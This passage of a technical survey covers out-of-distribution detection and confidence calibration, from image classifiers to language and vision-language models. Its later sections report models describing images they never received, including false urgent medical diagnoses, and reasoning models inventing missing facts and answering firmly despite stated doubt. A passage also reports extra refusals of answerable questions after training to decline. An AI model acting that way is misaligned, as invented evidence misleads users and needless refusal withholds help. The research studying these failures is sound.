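A background class separates the two kinds of doubt, as the "invalid" class does for scrambled sentences. Its ideal probability is 1 − r, which would be 0 for the first image above and 0.5 for the second. One can detect foreign images using either this probability or the highest probability among the ordinary labels. The latter reflects both kinds of doubt.

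Energy-based training uses the size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their energies are −2.41 and −12.41. In one published example, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Energy can therefore be used to detect out-of-distribution images with a classifier that has had no special training.

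To widen the difference, Liu and colleagues add a penalty with a weight of 0.1 to the usual loss:

mean max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

The first part penalises ordinary images whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises foreign images whose energy is below m_out. This creates a gap only if m_in is lower than m_out. The paper lists candidate values of −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, but the two ranges are probably swapped. With m_in = −7 and m_out = −27 as listed, an ordinary image and a foreign image could both have an energy of −10 and receive no penalty.

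Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with each method on the same auxiliary images. On CIFAR-10, FPR95, now with ordinary images as the positives, was 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with energy training. On CIFAR-100, it was 58.1% with outlier exposure and 47.6% with energy training. Ordinary test error on CIFAR-100 was 24.04% without either method, 24.30% with outlier exposure and 24.58% with energy training.

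However, energy training doesn't cure over-confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its ideal class probabilities are p(y | x), as if every image came from the training distribution. In the example with r = 0.5, the confidence would remain 0.9, and only a user who also checked the energy would see a warning.

### Comparing the methods under similar training

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all these versions on the same type of network. They used OpenImages for the foreign images because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and FPR95 (with ordinary images as the positives), both in per cent. The average covers several foreign sources that were not in the training data. The next column is for new images from OpenImages, and the last is for the other CIFAR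 set.

| Ordinary images and method | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | OpenImages | Other CIFAR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual loss | 95.16 | 53.0 | 63.7 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 95.06 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, background probability | 95.21 | 18.8 | 0.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, background class, top ordinary label | 95.21 | 16.5 | 1.7 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 94.13 | 18.6 | 1.4 | 65.6 |
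| CIFAR-100, usual loss | 77.16 | 67.6 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 77.19 | 35.0 | 1.3 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, background probability | 77.61 | 31.1 | 0.1 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100, background class, top ordinary label | 77.61 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 73.47 | 35.9 | 1.4 | 92.8 |

The treated models have similar averages, and the researchers found no clear winner across five combinations of datasets. Energy training no longer leads, and it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.7 points. But the comparison is uneven, because the energy model is a plain classifier fine-tuned for ten epochs.

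In the last two columns, the probability of the background class is almost perfect on new images from the foreign source used in training, but it is the worst score on the other CIFAR set. The two CIFAR sets have the same image size and a similar style, so a model that has learnt to separate CIFAR from OpenImages may well accept both. On CIFAR-100, every treated model accepts more images from the other CIFAR set than the untreated model does.

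This helps explain why the extra "invalid" class beat the entropy term on scrambled sentences. Gupta and colleagues tested on the same nine kinds of scrambling they used in training, where the probability of the extra class is theoretically the best score. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when the test images came from a different source than the foreign training images. With house numbers as the foreign training set, their extra class rejected none of the TinyImageNet or LSUN images, while the uniform target rejected about 10% of each. Both did worse than the untreated network, which rejected about 14%.

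For a new application, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend adding a background class and using the highest probability among the ordinary classes as the score, or combining a classifier and a separate detector in a similar way. Adding a class to a trained network can disrupt what it has learnt, so *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising plant diseases, restarts from general pretrained weights when it adds one. Outlier exposure can instead fine-tune the existing classifier.

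### Newer benchmarks and a challenge to the whole approach

The experiments described above mostly used small images and networks that are tiny by current standards, so their error rates don't indicate how well a large pretrained model would do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on a larger scale, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also added a harder test in which a system must reject new classes but still handle known classes under changed conditions, so a detector that flags every unusual photograph could do well on the older tests and fail this one.

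Similar-looking classes are still a problem. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that ordinary and foreign images are still hard to separate clearly, even with outlier exposure. It proposes mixing the logits of the two kinds of image during training, so that the output changes gradually between them, and reports smoother and more reliable separation.

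In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the approach itself is flawed, because a classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which label is right, not whether the input belongs to any of the classes. A classifier can have low confidence on an ambiguous ordinary image and high confidence on a foreign image that strongly resembles one class. They say this leads to errors that no choice of threshold can remove, and that larger models, more data and outlier exposure do not correct the mismatch. They also object to methods that measure how far an input's features lie from the training data, since a distant input need not be foreign.

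The calculation with two images at a confidence of 0.5 supports the argument against using confidence to detect images from outside the training distribution. The argument is weaker against using the probability of a background class, which does estimate where an image came from. But that estimate is only relative to the foreign images used in training, and with the CIFAR-100 classifier it failed to flag 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

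The objection matters less if the aim is to prevent unjustified confidence. Confidence should be low both for an ambiguous image and for one that fits no label, and training towards the uniform target encourages this in both cases. A user may still need to know why confidence is low. If a diagnostic system can't distinguish between two known diseases, another test might show which one the patient has, but if the patient has a disease outside the system's labels, choosing either would be a mistake.

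## Does the protection reach inputs that training did not cover?

Fine-tuning can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs that deserve low confidence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are meaningless. The remedy is therefore useful only if its effect carries over to inputs outside the negative set.

### Training on one kind of scrambling

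*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* tests this in its appendix. For each of nine ways of scrambling text, the researchers trained a model with an extra "invalid" class on that transformation alone, then tested it on all nine. The table gives the percentage of scrambled inputs flagged as invalid for seven of the models and five of the tests. The last column averages the eight transformations the model was not trained on.

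| Trained on | Shuffle | CopySort | Replace | Drop | PBSMT | Average on unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 99.62 | 98.81 | 49.45 | 32.87 | 52.25 | 74.7 |
| CopySort | 67.81 | 99.97 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 32.8 |
| Replace | 49.22 | 3.69 | 99.11 | 19.26 | 65.22 | 44.5 |
| Repeat | 78.88 | 98.61 | 22.05 | 33.00 | 58.25 | 71.0 |
| Drop | 94.42 | 97.74 | 82.90 | 94.81 | 42.02 | 87.4 |
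| CopyOne | 50.14 | 11.45 | 45.47 | 15.93 | 12.68 | 40.9 |
| PBSMT | 21.26 | 36.50 | 76.56 | 58.56 | 98.64 | 50.5 |

Every model is nearly perfect on the transformation it was trained on, but results on the others vary widely. Models trained on sorted, reversed or shuffled sentences catch at least 98.6% of one another's inputs, but only 18% to 33% of sentences with half their words deleted. The remaining words in those sentences are still in their original order, so a model trained to detect wrong word order may miss them. The model trained on deletion catches 83% to 99% of the other kinds of input, except for the output of the crude translation program (PBSMT), where it catches 42%.

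A model can recognise CopySort inputs largely by checking whether the two texts contain the same words, but this check does not detect random words or deletions. The results fit this explanation, since the model trained on CopySort detects 99.97% of CopySort inputs and about 1% or less of Replace, Drop and PBSMT inputs.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that protection transfers well between transformations of the same type, which is true of the reorderings but less so of the transformations based on importance scores. A model trained on Drop catches 83% of Replace inputs, but one trained on Replace catches only 19% of Drop inputs.

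These experiments tested only the extra class, and the entropy term may transfer differently. A model can have fairly low confidence on an unfamiliar fragment without classifying it as invalid. The appendix also doesn't report how many intact sentences each model rejected, so the model trained on Drop may catch more invalid inputs partly because it rejects more inputs of every kind.

### Why a ReLU network becomes confident far from its data

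There is a mathematical reason to expect gaps in the protection for ReLU networks, a common type of network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input to such a network eventually drives its confidence towards 1.

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), so it either passes on its input t or outputs zero. In any region of the input space where the same units are active, each logit is a linear function of the input:

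**z**(**x**) = V**x** + **a**

The network has a finite number of these regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line can't leave a region and later return to it. Now multiply an input **x** by a growing number α. The scaled input moves along a straight line, crosses a finite number of boundaries, and then stays in one region for good. In that region, the gap between the logits of labels k and l is

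α(**v**ₖ − **v**ₗ)·**x** + (aₖ − aₗ)

where **v**ₖ is row k of V. The first part grows with α while the second stays fixed. The label with the largest **v**ₖ·**x** therefore pulls further and further ahead, and its confidence approaches 1.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network uses ReLU units, or a variant called leaky ReLU, in ordinary layers such as fully connected or convolutional ones.
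- No two labels have identical rows of V in any region.
- The input can grow without limit.
- The direction of **x** is not one of the rare ones in which two labels tie for the lead.

A small invented example shows why a negative set doesn't prevent this. The input is a single number x, there are two labels, A and B, and the gap between the logits of B and A is

d(x) = 2x − 3·max(0, x − 2) + 1.01·max(0, x − 6)

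| x | Role | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | ordinary example of A | −4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | ordinary example of B | 4 | 0.98 |
| 6 | negative set | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | negative set | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20 | negative set | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 100 | not in training | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | not in training | 9.94 | 0.99995 |

On the three inputs in the negative set, the average cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is less than 0.001 above its minimum, so further training can reduce it very little. But the gap still has a slope of 0.01 beyond x = 6, and any nonzero slope produces near certainty over a long enough distance. Exactly uniform outputs at enough points in every outer region would force the slope to zero, but training only gets close to uniform. Hein and colleagues describe how to enforce equal slopes during training as an open question. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem,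 because dividing the gap by a constant only moves the point of near certainty further out.

They checked the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For networks with ordinary training, the median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of the scaled images are invalid because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem does not apply directly to inputs with such limits. However, when they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, the ordinarily trained networks still had over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

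The theorem matters more for systems whose inputs have no natural limit, such as some sensor readings, than for text. A word cannot be multiplied by 50, and BERT and RoBERTa contain attention layers, which are not piecewise linear. Even for text, though, near-uniform outputs on a finite set of inputs place few limits on outputs elsewhere.

### Searching for the worst case near each noise image

Hein and colleagues first tried training on noise images with a penalty on the log of the highest class probability. Half of these images were random pixels and half were training images with their pixels shuffled, and all were then smoothed. Their stronger method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), looks for the most confident point near each noise image x′ and applies the penalty there:

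L = −mean log f(y | x) + λ · mean max log conf(u)

The maximum is over all images u in which no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in x′ by more than 0.3. The method approximates this maximum by taking 40 steps in the direction that raises the confidence. Input reduction uses a similar search.

The table shows average confidence for a CIFAR-10 classifier, where 0.1 is the lowest possible value.

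| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst case found near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise images brought confidence on new noise down to the minimum, but a search close to the noise images still found images with an average confidence of 0.985. ACET mostly fixed this. Both methods also helped with images of house numbers, which neither had used in training. They made no difference on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the ordinary data and are the kind of unfamiliar image a user is more likely to encounter.

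ACET didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since every noise image needs 40 more passes through the network at each update. ACET doesn't guarantee protection, because the search can miss a more confident point and the network still uses ReLU units. In the scaling experiment, it raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but the factor stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

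### A guarantee from a density model

To get a guarantee far from the data, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed how the model calculates its probabilities. An ordinary network trained towards a uniform target on foreign images has to learn the ideal mixture, r · p(y | x) + (1 − r)/K, implicitly. Their method builds it into the model and calculates r, the probability that x is ordinary, from separate estimates of how common x is in each source:

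r(x) = p(x | in) / (p(x | in) + λ p(x | out))

Each estimate is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on different points. The method forces every curve for the foreign source to be at least twice as wide as the widest curve for the ordinary source. Far from all the data, the narrower curves fall towards zero much faster than the wider ones, so r also falls towards zero, whatever the logits are.

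Suppose each source has one Gaussian curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the ordinary source and 10 for the foreign one. With ten labels and λ = 1, the confidence can't exceed r + (1 − r)/10. This limit is 0.92 at x = 0, 0.19 at x = 3 and 0.10004 at x = 5. Even if a ReLU network inside the model assigned probability 1 to one label at x = 5, the model's final output would be almost uniform.

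Meinke and Hein derive a distance from the training data beyond which no label can have a probability above (1 + ε)/K, for any chosen ε. They also prove an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around any chosen point. For each of 200 noise images, they found the largest surrounding ball in which their model's confidence was provably at most 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched each ball for an image on which another model's confidence exceeded that model's median on ordinary images. The search succeeded every time against outlier exposure on all five datasets, and in 0% to 3.5% of cases against ACET.

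The method is reported to cause no loss of accuracy, but its test error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the plain network and 24.7% with outlier exposure. A more important limitation is that the guarantee depends on the density model. Gaussian mixtures can separate noise from photographs, but they describe photographs too crudely to give useful limits on confidence near ordinary data, so the guarantee is strongest for the inputs that are easiest to recognise as foreign.

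### Certified bounds around foreign images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried to obtain guarantees for realistic foreign images. One of their examples is a photograph of a chimpanzee shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no label for it. A network trained with outlier exposure gave the photograph low confidence, but became over-confident after barely visible changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel. With their new method, they could prove that no such change would raise the confidence above 22.7%.

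The method calculates how far each unit's output can move when the pixels change. If a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the gap between any two logits, and therefore on confidence. With ten labels, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + 9e^−0.5), or about 0.155. Training lowers these limits for foreign images, which came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

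The table compares outlier exposure with the certified method on foreign sets that neither used in training. The last two columns give AUROC when someone may alter the foreign images within a fixed limit. The value under attack shows how badly a model can fail, and no attack within that limit can push AUROC below the guaranteed value. All numbers are percentages.

| Ordinary / foreign images (pixel limit) | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Under attack | Guaranteed |
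|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 (0.03) | Outlier exposure | 95.5 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 (0.03) | Certified | 96.3 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| MNIST / letters (0.3) | Outlier exposure | 99.4 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST / letters (0.3) | Certified | 98.7 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (0.01) | Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (0.01) | Certified | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |

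The guarantee is excellent for a house-number classifier shown photographs but almost worthless for letters. The same network still detects unaltered letters very well, with an average confidence of 27.1% on them, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure. Meinke and Hein's density model has a guaranteed AUROC of zero in all these tests.

On CIFAR-10, the certified method also lowers AUROC on unaltered images. Some of the foreign training images show objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, so forcing low confidence all around them also lowers confidence on ordinary photographs. The version in the table reduces this effect by applying the worst-case limit only to the 80% of foreign images for which it is easiest to meet. Applying it to all of them raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but lowered AUROC on unaltered images to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network.

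Bitterwolf and colleagues emphasise that accuracy hardly fell, but Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, describe the earlier method as hard to train and a significant limit on accuracy. They are probably making different comparisons, since the 2020 experiments used fairly simple networks with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without certification, while the larger networks in Meinke and Hein's tests exceeded 94%. The 2021 method combines certified detection with high accuracy, and a change to the network's design provably prevents extreme confidence far from the data. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certified detection in a ball around an input for any type of network, with no additional training.

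A certificate of this kind covers the area around an image that someone has already examined. It doesn't guarantee a low limit for the next foreign image, so results on new sources are still empirical, as they are for any other detector.

### What can be learned from ordinary examples alone?

Learning theory can address whether any method could protect against every foreign source. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. Their learner receives labelled ordinary examples but no foreign ones, and at test time it must classify the ordinary inputs and flag the rest. They call the problem learnable if one algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of ordinary and foreign sources.

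If every pair of sources is permitted, the problem is not learnable, because the two sources may overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it remains unlearnable without overlap under three assumptions: for every possible input, some available detector would flag it; there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector may accept; and the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the detectors' flexibility as the largest number of points they can divide into two groups in every possible way. For fully connected networks and sources that don't overlap, the problem is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

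Suppose the ordinary source draws points from a list of a million, the foreign source draws from a different list of a million, and the two lists are closely interleaved. After 1,000 ordinary examples, the learner has seen at most 0.1% of the ordinary points. Nothing in those examples distinguishes the unseen ordinary points from the foreign ones beside them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a more optimistic conjecture by Fang and colleagues about sources that don't overlap. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed could depend on the sources, but detection was still not always learnable. It is learnable under this looser definition if every foreign input is more than some fixed distance τ from every ordinary one. The learner can then accept anything within τ of an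 example it has seen, since no such input can be foreign, and reject everything else. As examples accumulate, the accepted area comes to cover the ordinary source. Detection is also learnable for sources that don't overlap if the probability density of one of them changes smoothly enough.

These theorems don't directly rule out success with the entropy term, because a negative set gives the learner information that the theorems assume it lacks. They also concern worst-case guarantees, and Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learnable when foreign images clearly differ from ordinary ones in content and style. But a negative set provides examples of only some foreign sources, so the learner still needs an assumption about how the others differ from ordinary inputs.

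Text with words deleted fits the favourable assumptions badly. Deleting "Broncos" from a question changes only one word, so no wide gap separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Meaningful and reduced text also overlap somewhat, since people judged about 14% of the sentences that Drop had cut in half to be meaningful. Text of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, as the theorem for fully connected networks requires, but 10⁹⁴ strings are too many for this to help in practice.

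### Missing evidence or signs of damage?

How far the protection extends also depends on what the model learns from its negative set. If it learns to lower its confidence when the input doesn't settle the answer, it should handle many kinds of missing information, including kinds absent from training. The protection will fail on well-written unanswerable questions if the model instead learns to recognise broken grammar or very short questions.

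The tests on scrambled text suggest that models can learn fairly general signs of damage. The model trained only on deletions flagged 91% to 95% of reordered sentences, even though reordering removes no words. But those models had an "invalid" class, so recognising damage was their task. The random-deletion control on reduced inputs does not settle whether the entropy term's protection also reaches inputs that training did not cover.

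An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying damage and evidence independently. The Super Bowl passage, which gives a different practice site for each team, allows four versions of the same question:

| Question | Wording | Does the passage settle it? | Confidence if the model learnt missing evidence | Confidence if it learnt signs of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | intact | yes | high | high |
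| Where did the team practice for the Super Bowl? | intact | no | low | high |
| Broncos practice Super Bowl where | damaged | yes | high | low |
| team practice Super Bowl where | damaged | no | low | low |

Researchers would fine-tune with the entropy term using only the first and last types of question, then test on the other two. They would need many passages with at least two plausible answers, and people would have to confirm which questions each passage settles. The damaged questions would all be the same length so that the model could not use length to tell them apart.

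Let c be the average confidence on each type, with the first subscript for intact (I) or damaged (D) wording and the second for whether the evidence is present (E) or not (N). The effect of evidence is then

½[(c_IE − c_IN) + (c_DE − c_DN)]

and the effect of damage is

½[(c_IE − c_DE) + (c_IN − c_DN)]

A model with a confidence of 0.9 on all intact questions and 0.1 on all damaged ones would have an evidence effect of 0 and a damage effect of 0.8. If it had learnt only to detect missing evidence, the evidence effect would be 0.8 and the damage effect 0. Most models would probably fall in between, so the useful comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model must be confident on the unanswerable questions, or the entropy term would have nothing to correct.

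The two untrained types of question could also reveal different practical failures. If the model were highly confident on "Where did the team practice for the Super Bowl?", it would still be over-confident on fluent text. Entropy regularisation would have created a new problem if the model had low confidence on "Broncos practice Super Bowl where", because the passage answers that question and people often type search queries in that form.

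## What becomes of the method in models that write their answers?

The classifiers in most of these experiments choose from a fixed set of labels or text positions. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. One could still train it to raise the entropy of those probabilities on reduced inputs, but the result would be of little use.

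### Why high entropy is the wrong target for written text

When an entailment classifier gives each of its three labels a probability of one third, a user can see that the model is uncertain. When a language model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens at each step, the entropy is at its maximum, log 50,000 or about 10.8. But the model then writes a random string of word fragments, so the user doesn't learn that the question has no answer.

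Entropy over tokens also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose the question is where the Broncos practised, and a model writes "Stanford University" half the time and "They used the facilities at Stanford" the other half. Both responses name the same place, but the entropy over them is log 2, or 0.69. A model that splits equally between "Stanford University" and "San Jose State" has the same entropy, although its responses name different places.

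Semantic entropy distinguishes these two cases. It groups responses with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. The model that only varies its wording scores 0, and the one that wavers between two places scores 0.69. If S is the wording of a response and M is its meaning, and each wording has one meaning, then

H(S) = H(M) + H(S | M)

With probabilities of 0.45 for each of the two Stanford responses and 0.10 for San Jose State, H(S) is 0.95. Of this, 0.33 comes from doubt about the place and 0.62 from doubt about the wording. An entropy term on H(S) could therefore reward a model for spreading probability over many wordings of the same unjustified answer.

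Raising H(M) would avoid that problem, but the model would then pick an answer at random and state it as firmly as before, so someone who asks only once would see no sign of doubt. A better target is a response that declines to answer or states a low confidence. Declining is more like the extra "invalid" class than the entropy term, because a model that has learnt to write "The passage does not say which team you mean" gives that sentence a high probability, and its entropy on the reduced question is therefore low.

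Entropy across sampled answers can still help as a measurement. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sample several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B, represent the meaning of each as a vector, and compute

H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a normalised matrix of similarities between the answers. If all the answers mean the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. Two equally common and completely dissimilar answers give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. The researchers convert this entropy into a probability of error, using held-out questions with known answers, and then train the model by reinforcement learning to state that probability. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the ECE from 42.0% to 7.2%. On school arithmetic, which they did not use in training, it fell from 32.2% to 3.2%.

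The method depends on the model's answers varying when it is given the same input repeatedly. If a model gives the same answer to the question "did" every time, the entropy is zero, and the training would teach it to state high confidence on the kind of input that concerned Feng and colleagues.

### Answering without the image

A simple way to reduce the input of a vision-language model is to leave out the image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from 2025. They counted a response as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. On average, the models did this more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions like those often used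 in benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The invented details can be harmful. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several types of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Diseases were more common in its responses than normal findings and refusals combined, and the diseases included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

The researchers also ran standard benchmarks with the images removed. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without images for three of them. The figures without images come from the paper's counts of correctly answered questions.

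| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 / 43.8 | 63.5 / 44.9 | 68.8 / 32.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 / 43.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 77.8 / 37.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0 / 47.9 | 68.0 / 49.6 | 81.0 / 44.6 |

Asadi and colleagues report that, across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. In the table the share ranges from 47% to 75%. They also write that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical benchmarks here. Random guessing would score 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on MMMU-Pro, so luck explains some of the remaining accuracy, but every model did clearly better than chance.

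The questions contain real clues to the answers, as the hypotheses in entailment datasets do. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays without showing it any of the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the large models they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A correct answer without the image therefore doesn't prove that a model is over-confident. The models' fault is describing visual evidence they never received.

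When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if it has an image. That is possible, but they tested only one model and one change of instruction, so they can't rule out other effects of the wording.

Mirages are harder to identify when the model does receive an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a response by comparing it with the model's response to the same question without the image. It then tests whether the model's internal activations predict the label. The comparison is much like leave-one-out, with the whole image as the piece removed.

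### Answering without the facts

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did something similar with text in *AbstentionBench*. They took mathematics and science problems that state some facts before asking a question, and deleted everything except the question. An invented problem such as "Lisa has 7 chickens, and each lays 6 eggs. How many eggs does she have?" would become "How many eggs does she have?" Unlike most reduced inputs, the result is grammatical.

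They combined three datasets of this kind with 17 existing ones, for a total of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They then measured how often 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 declined to answer, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

How often models abstained varied greatly between datasets. They almost always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical questions that left out key details. Model size made little difference, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

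Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

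The training objective is a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for reaching a known correct answer. If every training problem has an answer, declining to answer never earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models saved after successive stages of training and found that this kind of reinforcement learning lowered abstention.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Training would then mainly need to change what the models write, since they can already make the distinction.

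However, a model may still be able to answer a question that its context doesn't settle. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that look up documents before answering. They call the context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas.

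Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient, but leading models also gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time. Many of the correct answers were to questions the models couldn't answer without documents, so even insufficient context had helped. A rule that made a model decline whenever its context was insufficient would lose all of these. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user wants the best available answer or only what the documents support.

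A model that writes its answers can also respond to each possible meaning of an unclear question, which a classifier cannot do. Joren and colleagues discuss the question "What sport does Mia play?" with a context that mentions one Mia who plays basketball and another who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it answers the question for either person. By the same reasoning, a model asked "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" could reply that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, which would be more helpful than a high-entropy output or a refusal.

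### Training a model to decline

The closest successor to entropy regularisation on reduced inputs replaces the high-entropy target with a written refusal. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, blame the training objective for mirages, much as Feng and colleagues blamed it for over-confidence on reduced text. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, but only by

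I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

If the wording of a question makes one of two answers 90% likely and the image shows which is correct, ignoring the image raises the average loss by only 0.33 nats. Ordinary training also includes no blank or mismatched images, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to them.

Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model, to match questions with the right images. The second fine-tunes the language model on four versions of each question:

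- with its own image, where the target is the correct answer
- with a black image, where the target is a sentence saying that the image is blank
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray, where the target is a sentence saying that the image does not show what the question asks about
- with an image of an unrelated kind, with the same target sentence

The loss in the second stage is the average of −log p(target) over the four versions.

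Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten models, some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained versions. They measured how often each model answered as if a blank or wrong image were the right one. This rate fell in every case, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
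|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirages on unrelated images | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Refusals on correct images | 2.6 | 14.8 |

These results bear on whether training teaches a model to notice missing evidence or only signs of damage. A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, but a wrong X-ray is an intact image, so the model has to compare it with the question. The mirage rate fell by over 99% on black images but by only about a third on wrong X-rays. The model seems to have learnt something about evidence, but it learnt to recognise blank images much more reliably.

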